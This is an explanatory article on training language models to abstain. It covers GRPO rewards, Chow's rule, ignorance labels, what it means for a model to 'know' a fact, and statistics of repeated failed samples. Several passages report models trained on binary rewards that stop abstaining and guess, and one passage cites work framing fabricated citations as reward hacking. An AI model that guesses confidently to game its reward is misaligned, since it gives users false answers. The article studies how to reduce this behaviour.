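# What counts as ground truth for model ignorance in reinforcement learning signals

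## How models are trained to answer or say "I don't know"

When a large language model is asked for a fact it doesn't know, it often gives a fluent, specific and wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Developers would usually prefer an abstention, a response such as "I don't know" in which the model declines to answer. One way to train models to abstain is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

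Some scoring schemes reward abstention only when the model does not know the answer. These schemes need an ignorance label for each question that the particular model being trained does not know how to answer. Question datasets include answers but not ignorance labels, because models differ in what they know. Researchers therefore estimate the label from the model's failed attempts, disagreement among its answers, or activity inside the network. The effect of a bad estimate on the model depends on the training method.

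### Learning from a group of samples

Training starts from a set of questions with reference answers. For each question, the training program randomly samples a group of G responses from the model. A grader, which can be a plain text comparison or a second language model, checks each response against the reference answer, and the result determines the response's reward. The update then raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

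Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, does this through a number called the advantage. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, who used GRPO to train models to abstain, give the advantage of sample i as

A_i = (r_i − mean of r_1 … r_G) / (standard deviation of r_1 … r_G)

where r_i is the reward of sample i. Take a group of eight in which two samples are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct sample gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Had six of the eight been correct, a correct sample would get only +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. Rare successes get a strong push, and so do rare failures.

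Only differences within the group matter. If all eight samples are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the question teaches the model nothing. The same holds if all eight are right. (The standard deviation is then zero too, and implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

Training also cannot reinforce a response that never appears among the samples. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on hard mathematics problems. Before training, the model abstained on 0.03% of them. After training with a reward that ranked abstention above a wrong answer, it abstained on none, although its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. The researchers attribute the lack of abstention to insufficient exploration, because the model produced "I don't know" so rarely that the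 algorithm had almost nothing to reinforce.

### Why guessing pays

The simplest reward is binary, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the success rate p is the probability that a single sample is correct, answering has an average reward of p and abstaining has a reward of 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday gets a higher average reward by naming a day, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than by saying "I don't know."

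Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove this for any beliefs a test-taker might hold. In their proof, there are finitely many plausible responses and at least one is correct, so some response has a positive chance of scoring 1, while an abstention has none. Their article in *Nature* grew out of a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

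Kalai and colleagues target evaluation more than training. Developers choose data, methods and models by benchmark scores, so a technique that reduces hallucination but also lowers accuracy looks like a step backwards. They demonstrated this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, using a crude safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when one point was deducted for each wrong answer.

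The incentive also appears when the binary score is the training reward. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. With prompting alone and no retrieved documents, the model answered 40.1% of questions correctly and 44.5% incorrectly, so it abstained on about 15%. After training on a binary reward, it answered 42.8% correctly and 57.2% incorrectly. These add up to 100%, so the model had stopped abstaining. Its error rate rose by 12.7 percentage points, while its accuracy rose by 2.7.

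### The ternary reward and Chow's rule

The usual remedy is to penalize wrong answers. A ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where the designer picks the size of the penalty λ. Jha and colleagues trace the idea in question answering to a 2019 paper by Fréderic Godin, Anjishnu Kumar and Arpit Mittal.

Answering now earns +1 with probability p and −λ with probability 1 − p. The average is

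p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better exactly when (1 + λ)p is larger than λ, that is, when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

This is Chow's rule, after a 1970 result on when a classifier should decline to classify. The threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82, when λ = 4.5. If the model succeeds on a question 60% of the time, answering it gains an average of 0.2 when λ = 1 and loses an average of 1.2 when λ = 4.5, so the model should answer only in the first case. Setting λ to zero removes the threshold and brings back the incentive to guess.

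Designers can also keep the penalty fixed and vary the reward for abstaining. Jha and colleagues did this, giving +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know"; by the same algebra, the threshold is (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Granite-3.3-2B abstains | Qwen-3-4B abstains |
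|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The first row fits the rule. A blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, so abstaining gains nothing at a threshold of 0.25, and both models stopped doing it. The last row fits less well. Granite answered 46.8% of these questions correctly before training, and its success rate very likely exceeded 0.65 on some of them, yet it ended up always abstaining. The test set held only around 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be noise.

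Training doesn't require knowing the model's success rate in advance, because the group of samples gives a rough estimate of it. Suppose four of eight samples are correct, two are wrong and two abstain. With λ = 1, the average reward is +0.25, so an abstention, which earns 0, is below average and training discourages it. With λ = 4.5, the average is −0.625, so training makes abstaining more likely. An abstention beats the group's average when the share of correct samples among those that attempted an answer is below λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule with the observed share in place of p.

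GRPO's division by the standard deviation can override the threshold set by the penalty λ. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze the case where a model abstains so often that a group contains at most one attempted answer. That answer's advantage is then plus or minus the square root of G − 1, about 2.65 in a group of eight, whatever the penalty. Right and wrong answers therefore have equal weight, as if λ were 1, and the effective threshold becomes 1/2. With λ = 4.5, training would then encourage answers on questions with success rates between 0.50 and 0.82, where the reward as written favors abstention.

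On CRAG, the plain ternary reward with λ = 1 largely worked as intended. Wei and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, again without retrieved documents, answered 38.7% of questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly, compared with 42.8% and 57.2% under the binary reward.

### How the argument about guessing has fared

Benchmark makers have adopted the argument against binary grading. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, cites it as a reason to score wrong guesses below abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a net score for the current version that runs from −100 to 100. Refusing carries no penalty, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The company's general ranking of models now includes the test. According to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 gives it 10% of the total for accuracy and another 5% for not hallucinating. Che and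 colleagues describe a growing line of work that uses the penalty for wrong answers directly as a training reward.

The argument has met more reservations as an account of why models hallucinate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model that cannot retrieve the fact and a reward that discourages abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two other explanations alongside theirs. One is a proof that no computable model can be right on every input, and the other is that people who rate responses tend to prefer agreement, which trains models to agree. Neither contradicts the arithmetic of guessing, but both suggest that fixing the score will not remove every false answer.

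Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. This has worked poorly in tests. The four frontier models in their study did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested smaller open models and found that adding one line, which limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity to the scoring rule. Abstention stayed low as penalties rose, even though the models would often have scored better by applying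 the optimal rule to their own stated confidence.

Training on the penalty, rather than just announcing it, should help, but an incentive to abstain below a threshold does not teach a model to recognize when it is below that threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and offers some evidence for it. Reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-14B produced no consistent gains, though they used only 504 questions. A separate component trained to judge the model's finished answers did better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

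### Rewards with and without an ignorance label

The plain ternary reward gives "I don't know" a 0 on every question, whether the model would answer correctly nine times in ten or never. Training distinguishes these cases only through the rewards that the other samples in the group receive. To reward well-placed abstention directly, a designer must first decide which questions count as unknown to the model.

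Wei and colleagues tried this too, with what they call a knowledge-enhanced reward. Before training, they labeled a question as outside the model's knowledge if none of 256 sampled answers was correct. The reward then depended on that label. Their version for three outcomes appears below beside the simpler schemes.

| Reward | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
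| Ternary | +1 | 0 | −λ |
| With a label, question marked as known | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| With a label, question marked as unknown | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The rewards in the bottom row don't depend on the model's success rate. Once a question is marked as unknown to the model, abstaining earns +1 and any attempt earns −1, even a correct one. If the label is wrong, or if the model learns the answer during training, the reward keeps penalizing correct answers. A ternary reward without labels relies on the grader to judge each response, while a labelled reward also relies on a claim about what the model knows, fixed before the model responds. In the experiments, the plain ternary reward generally did better than the labelled one, but this result applies to one way of assigning labels, not to labels in general.

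Labels of this kind come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer each training question once, marked the question as "uncertain" if the answer didn't match the reference, and trained the model to add "I am unsure" when answering those questions. A variant that didn't use reference answers drew ten answers per question and marked as uncertain the half of the questions whose answers varied most.

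How well a model performs after such training is weak evidence that the labels were right. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, Jha and colleagues taught Granite to say "I don't know" either on questions it had got wrong or on a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning with the same abstention reward, the model taught with random labels got 35% of questions correct and 26% wrong, while the one taught with error-based labels got 21.3% correct and 33.7% wrong. They suspect that the error-based labels taught too much abstention, since the model answered "I don't know" about 60% of the time after being taught with them. If so, the difference in results came from the number of "I don't know" labels rather than their accuracy.

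A reference answer is right or wrong because of something outside the model, such as the date on a birth certificate, but an ignorance label describes the model itself at one point in its training. Because a single wrong answer may come from an unlucky sample or an error in the dataset, it is unclear what would make such a label true.

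## What it means for a model not to know something

Whether an ignorance label is true depends on what counts as knowing. Researchers use "knowing" for at least four properties of a model, and a model can have some without the others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that doesn't answer Oasis may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to recall it.

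### Four meanings of "knows"

In everyday use, someone who knows an answer can give it when asked. By this standard, a model knows an answer if it produces it reliably, meaning that its success rate p exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question with "Oasis" in 6 of 200 samples and names other Manchester bands in the remaining 194. Its success rate is about 0.03, so in this sense it doesn't know the answer.

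A weaker sense of knowing requires only that the model produce the answer sometimes. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. The model in the example passed with 200 samples but would pass only about one time in five with 8, so whether it counts as knowing the answer depends on how many samples the researcher draws. Wei and colleagues used this sense when they marked a question as unknown after 256 failures.

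This sense also gives credit for lucky guesses. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates philosophical accounts of knowledge for language models. It notes that Crispin Sartwell excludes lucky guesses because a guess is not a belief, while Robert Nozick excludes them because nothing justifies them. The paper defines a model's belief as high confidence in a claim relative to competing claims. A model that spreads its answers over a dozen Manchester bands has no such confidence in Oasis, even if it sometimes gives that answer.

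A model may also rank the right answer above wrong ones without ever producing it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge this way, relative to a scoring method, which is any procedure that uses the model to assign a number to a proposed answer. For one question, their measure is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

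and the definition averages this over different phrasings of the question. For the Boardwalk question, take "Oasis" and "the band Oasis" as correct answers and "The Stone Roses", "Happy Mondays" and "James" as wrong ones. That makes six pairs. If "Oasis" outscores all three wrong answers and "the band Oasis" outscores two of them, K is 5/6. Random scores would give about 1/2. Full knowledge requires K = 1, with every correct answer above every wrong one.

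Finally, a model may encode a fact, meaning its parameters hold the fact whether or not the model can give it in answer to a question. Nobody can look up a fact directly in the parameters, so Calderon and colleagues test for encoding through behavior. They give the model a passage like the one that probably contained the fact in its training data, such as an encyclopedia entry on Oasis, cut off just before the name of the club where the band first played. If the model can finish the sentence with "the Boardwalk", they count the fact as encoded. The same model might still fail when asked which band first played there.

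All of these tests need a rule about wording. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a model as knowing a fact if the probability of the right answer exceeds a threshold under at least one phrasing, and as not knowing it otherwise. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, uses a similar definition and points out that researchers can try only a limited set of phrasings. Under these definitions, one successful phrasing is enough to show that a model knows a fact, but no experiment can show that it doesn't, because that would require testing every possible phrasing.

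### Ranking an answer that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues used K to test whether models hold more facts than they express. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and used another language model to grade them.

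The researchers then scored the distinct answers in four ways. Three of the scores used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when prompted to check it. The fourth score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For every model and every type of question, the probe gave a higher average K than any of the output scores. On average, its K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output score's.

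The gap ranged from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because the checking prompt worked well on it; the probe's lead over the two scores based on generating the answer was considerably larger. The amount of knowledge that appears hidden therefore depends on both the model and how researchers question it. Because the gap varied so much across three models of similar size, a correction for hidden knowledge worked out on one model would be of little use on another.

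One of the paper's examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a generation probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The two correct and four wrong candidates formed eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Generation probability ordered three of these pairs correctly, the checking prompt five, and the probe all eight. Yet the probe put the chance of being correct at only 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo". K measures only order, so it can equal 1 even when every candidate's estimated chance of being correct is below 0.5.

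On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For these, the researchers added the true answer to the list by hand and had the probe score it with the others. The probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate on 9% of all questions, or roughly one in six of those with no correct sample. Also requiring a generation probability below 0.01 lowered the 9% to 7.2%.

Chance cannot explain this. The lists for the marriage questions contained more than 200 distinct wrong answers on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right spouse first.

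### Recognition or knowledge

Because the researchers supplied the true answer themselves, the result might show only that the model can recognize it. Taking each model's most likely continuation at every step gave a correct answer on 21.2% of the questions. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the model's own 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers also added the true answers missing from those samples, so most of the gain depended on their already knowing the answers.

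The natural explanation for recognizing the correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones is that the model's parameters link the question to the answer. But a probe that classifies single statements as true or false may only detect whether the model is uncertain. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question and trained the probe mainly on questions the model could answer. However, all the wrong answers came from the model's own samples, and a fuller list might have included a wrong answer that the probe ranked above the correct one.

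The true answer might also stand out for reasons unrelated to the question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested for this on logic exercises, where a model judged whether a conclusion followed from some premises. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still scored 0.82 with the premises removed, because many invalid conclusions looked implausible on their own. In *Inside-Out*, a real person's name might likewise look more convincing than one the model made up. The output scores there came from the same question and answer, so comparing them with the probe does not rule this out.

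Villuri and colleagues also argue that most "hidden" knowledge is already visible in output probabilities. The small model Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid, because its output score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no". Yet the difference between the two scores separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.89, and moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. This criticism applies only partly to *Inside-Out*, because K depends on the order of the scores and a misplaced cut-off cannot lower it. The logic exercises were also synthetic, and the models had at most eight billion parameters.

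Multiple-choice tests are weaker evidence of knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes pick the right option more often than the models do, and takes this as a sign of knowledge that the models fail to use. But models can also choose correctly without having stored the relevant fact. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2, an open model family with public training data, about events after its release. They kept only the questions that three sizes of the model each failed in all 11 open-ended attempts. When these questions came with answer options, the largest model chose correctly on about 44% of them. It could not have stored those answers, so plausibility and luck must explain the result.

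Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried to separate recognition from the information that a hint gives away. They supplied the first token of the right answer, which can be a whole word or just a few letters, and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers longer than one token. But a hint can also help a model that doesn't know the answer. For example, a model that knows only that a band is from Manchester might guess Oasis when given the first letter "O".

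The researchers therefore paired each correct start with a wrong one that led to the same type of answer and had a similar probability beforehand. They used only questions for which the correct start was not among the model's own leading candidates. The four models tested continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So the models tended to recognize correct starts that they would not have produced. But they continued the wrong start more confidently in at least a third of cases, so the signal is too weak to show whether a model knows the answer to any one question.

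Being able to recognize correct answers also did little to help the models find them on their own. When Llama-3.1-8B tried 36 possible first characters and picked the continuation it scored highest, it gained about as much as from an ordinary search over likely answers. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually scored one of its own wrong answers higher. On the Boardwalk question, such a model might score "Oasis" above most bands that someone suggested and still answer "The Stone Roses".

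### Encoded facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues studied much stronger models and used no internal activations. They built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each, and tested 13 models on it. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

To count as encoding a fact, a model had to pass at least one of two tasks. Both gave it the source text up to the point where the answer would appear. The model had to complete the sentence in one task and answer a direct question about the missing part in the other. To count as knowing the fact, it had to pass all four separate questions without the source text. Two followed the order of the text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

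The researchers asked the knowledge questions with and without thinking, their term for letting a model generate text before it answers. They tested encoding only without thinking, so a model could not pass by working out the answer. The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for five of the models.

| Model | Encoded, recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, not recalled | Not encoded | Not encoded, answered with thinking |
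|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

According to Calderon and colleagues, the frontier models of the time encoded 95 to 98% of the facts (92% for GPT-5.2) but failed to recall 25 to 33% without thinking. Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but the share they encoded and could not recall also grew. Most of the strongest models' errors were on facts they had encoded.

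The size of this recall gap depends partly on the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed the four-question test on about 35% of the facts it encoded, but it failed the questions that followed the direction of the text on only 17%. Encoding is also easier to show when the prompt reproduces a passage that the model has probably memorized. The facts came from Wikipedia and were filtered for a single clear answer, so encoding rates may be much lower for obscure or disputed facts.

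Still, the pattern of failures suggests trouble with recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Among encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones directly but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model, but in multiple-choice form they were about as easy as direct ones, or easier. That fits a model that has encoded the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk but has trouble recalling it in reverse. However, OLMo 2's results show that answer options can help even when a model hasn't encoded the fact.

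In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach a fact it already holds. More varied answers could also produce a correct one more often by luck, but they would not raise the share of questions answered correctly nearly every time, as thinking did for most of these models. The conclusion does not extend to every kind of step-by-step answer, because consistency fell in the Gemma models, which had to be prompted to think.

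Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*, which seems to be accessible only through a model's activations, may include facts that the model can recall in the right context. The 1,000 samples in *Inside-Out* all came from a single phrasing of each question, with an instruction to give only the answer. Another wording, or a chance to reason first, might have produced some of the missing answers. Sok and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. When the model reasoned before answering, at least one of 16 samples was correct for 77% of the errors that the first-token hint had fixed. But neither *Inside-Out* nor *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* combined a probe with varied prompts on the same questions, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

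### Missing facts and unsolved problems

The distinction between encoding and recall works for facts but less well for reasoning problems. The answer to a new mathematics problem is not in the training text, so the model has to compute it. A wrong answer may come from a slip, a method the model lacks, or too little computation. More computation can help in the first and third cases. But if the model has never encountered the name of a band, more computation can only improve its guess.

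Ye and colleagues separate questions about facts from problems that require reasoning. When a model answers correctly about a fact outside its training data, they suspect that it guessed or was accidentally exposed to the fact. When it solves a new mathematics problem, they treat the success as possible evidence that it has learned to reason. Absence from the training data is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't know a fact, such as the result of an election held after training ended, but poor evidence that it cannot solve a problem.

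On the logic exercises, Qwen3-0.6B scored 50% when it had to reply with one word, but about 90% when it could first generate up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. A probe can find little about an answer that the model has not yet computed. Villuri and colleagues also asked the model to check the final position of an ant after a series of moves on a grid. After two or three moves, a probe could partly tell right positions from wrong ones, with a score of 0.70. After four to six moves, the score was 0.58, close to chance.

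Predicting failure in advance may also be harder for reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Cencerrado and colleagues that used a probe on a model's activations just after the question. The probe predicted better than chance whether the model would answer trivia questions correctly, but did less well on mathematics.

Ranking also means something different for problems. A model may recognize the right solution to an equation by substituting it and checking that both sides match, without having stored the solution or being able to find it.

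Some factual answers mix recall with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that has not encoded where Oasis first played. It might still recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for new bands, and so correctly guess the Boardwalk. The same reasoning would give a wrong answer for a Manchester band that first played elsewhere.

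### The meaning that an abstention reward needs

A user normally gets one response to a question and needs it to be right. By Chow's rule, a model that names Oasis in 3% of samples should abstain on the Boardwalk question unless the penalty for a wrong answer is close to zero, even if its parameters contain the fact and a probe could pick out the answer. For this purpose, a model knows an answer only if it produces it reliably enough to meet Chow's threshold.

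Labeling a question as known because the model occasionally answers it correctly is too lenient by this standard. If the model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, at least one of 256 samples will almost certainly be correct. The question then counts as known, and the model gets no bonus for abstaining, although 98% of its answers are wrong. Such questions may be common. In *Inside-Out*, the models' default answers were right on about 21% of questions, while at least one of 1,000 samples was right on about 44%. So on more than a fifth of the questions, the models sometimes produced the right answer but did not give it by default.

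Labels based on ranking or encoding would also overstate what the model knows. For 12% of the facts in the benchmark, GPT-5 had encoded the fact but could not recall it, even with thinking. A reward that treated these facts as known would discourage the model from saying "I don't know" when its answer was likely to be wrong. A model that says "I don't know" about such a fact is no more dishonest than a person who says it when they can't recall a name.

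Whether a model has encoded a fact matters more when developers decide what to do about its ignorance. If it has not, it can only learn the fact from new training data or look it up, and until then abstaining is the best it can do. If it has, training might improve its recall, but rewarding abstention too strongly could stop the model from making the attempts it needs to improve. A developer might therefore want the model to abstain now on a question that the next round of training should teach it to answer.

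Whether a model reliably produces the correct answer depends on the wording of the question, so a label for reliable production applies to a question rather than to a fact. A model might rightly answer when someone asks where Oasis first played, and rightly abstain when someone asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. This inconsistency would be odd in a person, and it fails Sartwell's requirement, as Fierro and colleagues present it, that beliefs form a coherent system. It is acceptable for an abstention reward, since each response is still the better choice for the question asked.

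The label also depends on how people will run the model. GPT-5 could recall about a fifth of the facts only with thinking. If researchers estimated its success rate from answers without thinking and then released it with thinking turned on, they would have trained it to abstain on questions it could usually answer.

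## What a run of failed attempts does and does not prove

The simplest way to check whether a model can answer a question is to ask it several times and grade the answers. If every attempt fails, that limits how high the model's success rate can be, but it doesn't show why the model failed or whether it would fail under other conditions. Repeated failures therefore don't establish that the model doesn't know the answer, which is what Wei and colleagues concluded after 256 failures.

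### How far failures limit the success rate

Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All k samples then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody can observe p directly. Researchers therefore draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. For the model that named Oasis in 6 of 200 samples, the formula gives a pass@8 of 0.22. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments. Putting c/n in place of p in the first formula would give values that are too low on average.

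When no sample is correct, the estimator gives 0 for every k, whatever the true success rate. A more useful calculation asks how large p could be. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n when n is large. If p were higher than this, a run of n failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The table gives this upper bound, and the chance of the same run for a model that succeeds 2% of the time.

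| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of this run if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 85% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 52% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 27% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost 0 |

A model that solves a question 2% of the time has a pass@256 of over 99% on it, yet it usually fails all of its first eight attempts. Many training runs sample only eight attempts per question. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, warn against treating questions with no success in a group as unsolvable. A question with a 5% success rate will produce no correct answer 66% of the time with eight samples, 44% with 16 and 19% with 32.

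Eight straight failures can be much better evidence that the model should abstain than that it never succeeds. With a penalty of λ = 1, Chow's rule says that the model should answer only if p is above 0.5, and at that success rate five straight failures would occur only 3% of the time. With λ = 0.1 the threshold falls to about 0.09, and it takes 32 straight failures to bring the probability below 5%. Requiring all eight samples to fail also misses many questions on which the model should abstain. If p is 0.3 and λ = 1, the model should abstain, but all eight samples fail only 6% of the time.

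### Three explanations for the same failures

Suppose that, before sampling, a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the model cannot answer the question at all, a 60% chance that it succeeds 2% of the time, and a 10% chance that the question is broken. A broken question might have a wrong reference answer, so that the grader rejects a correct response.

Bayes' rule updates these beliefs by multiplying each prior probability by the chance of the observed failures under that explanation, then dividing by the total. If the model cannot answer or the question is broken, every sample fails, so those priors are multiplied by 1. The remaining prior is multiplied by 0.98^n after n failures. After eight failures, the three products are 0.30, 0.51 and 0.10, which sum to 0.91.

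| Failures in a row | Model cannot answer | Model succeeds 2% of the time | Question is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Eight failures barely change the researcher's beliefs. After 256, the researcher can almost rule out that the model occasionally succeeds, but an inability to answer is still three times as likely as a broken question, the same ratio as before any sampling. More failures would not change that ratio, so the researcher would need another kind of evidence, such as a check of the reference answer against its source.

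Extra sampling also raises the share of broken questions in the remaining set, here from 10% to 25%, because it removes questions that the model sometimes gets right. Only audits can establish how common broken questions are in real datasets.

The example simplifies "cannot answer" to a success rate of zero, but in practice it means a success rate too low to notice. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail 256 times in a row 97% of the time, so an ordinary amount of sampling cannot distinguish it from a model that never succeeds. A success rate of exactly zero may not exist. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts.

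### The success rate depends on the setup

These calculations hold for one model under one set of conditions. Changing the conditions changes p, sometimes from almost zero to almost one.

A run of failures can reflect the limit on response length rather than the model's ability. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested two small Qwen3.5 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, with thinking turned on and 64 samples per problem. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, between 84% and 90% of responses were cut off before reaching a final answer, and pass@64 was 40.0%. With a limit four times as long, pass@64 was 96.7%. So for at least 17 of the 30 problems, 64 straight failures under the shorter limit were almost no evidence about the models' mathematical ability.

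The same limit distorted a comparison of languages. Turning thinking on lowered pass@64 from 91.7% to 40.0% on the English problems, but only from 88.3% to 85.0% on the Turkish translations. The models hit the limit less than half as often in Turkish. Someone who saw only the results with thinking would have wrongly concluded that the models were far better at mathematics in Turkish than in English.

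The number of failures also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Yue and colleagues found that their base models, which had not yet had reinforcement learning, did worse at temperatures above 1.0 because their text became less coherent, while the models trained with reinforcement learning were fairly stable. The rule for finding the answer in a response also affects the count. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box, the base model's measured success rose on every benchmark, so some apparent failures had been formatting errors.

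Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) pooled 224 attempts per problem in *Beyond Compression* to depend less on one wording. They drew 48 from the original text and 16 from each of 11 variants: three paraphrases, three versions with changed numbers and five translations. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved 53% of the problems under at least one paraphrase, but only 26% under all three.

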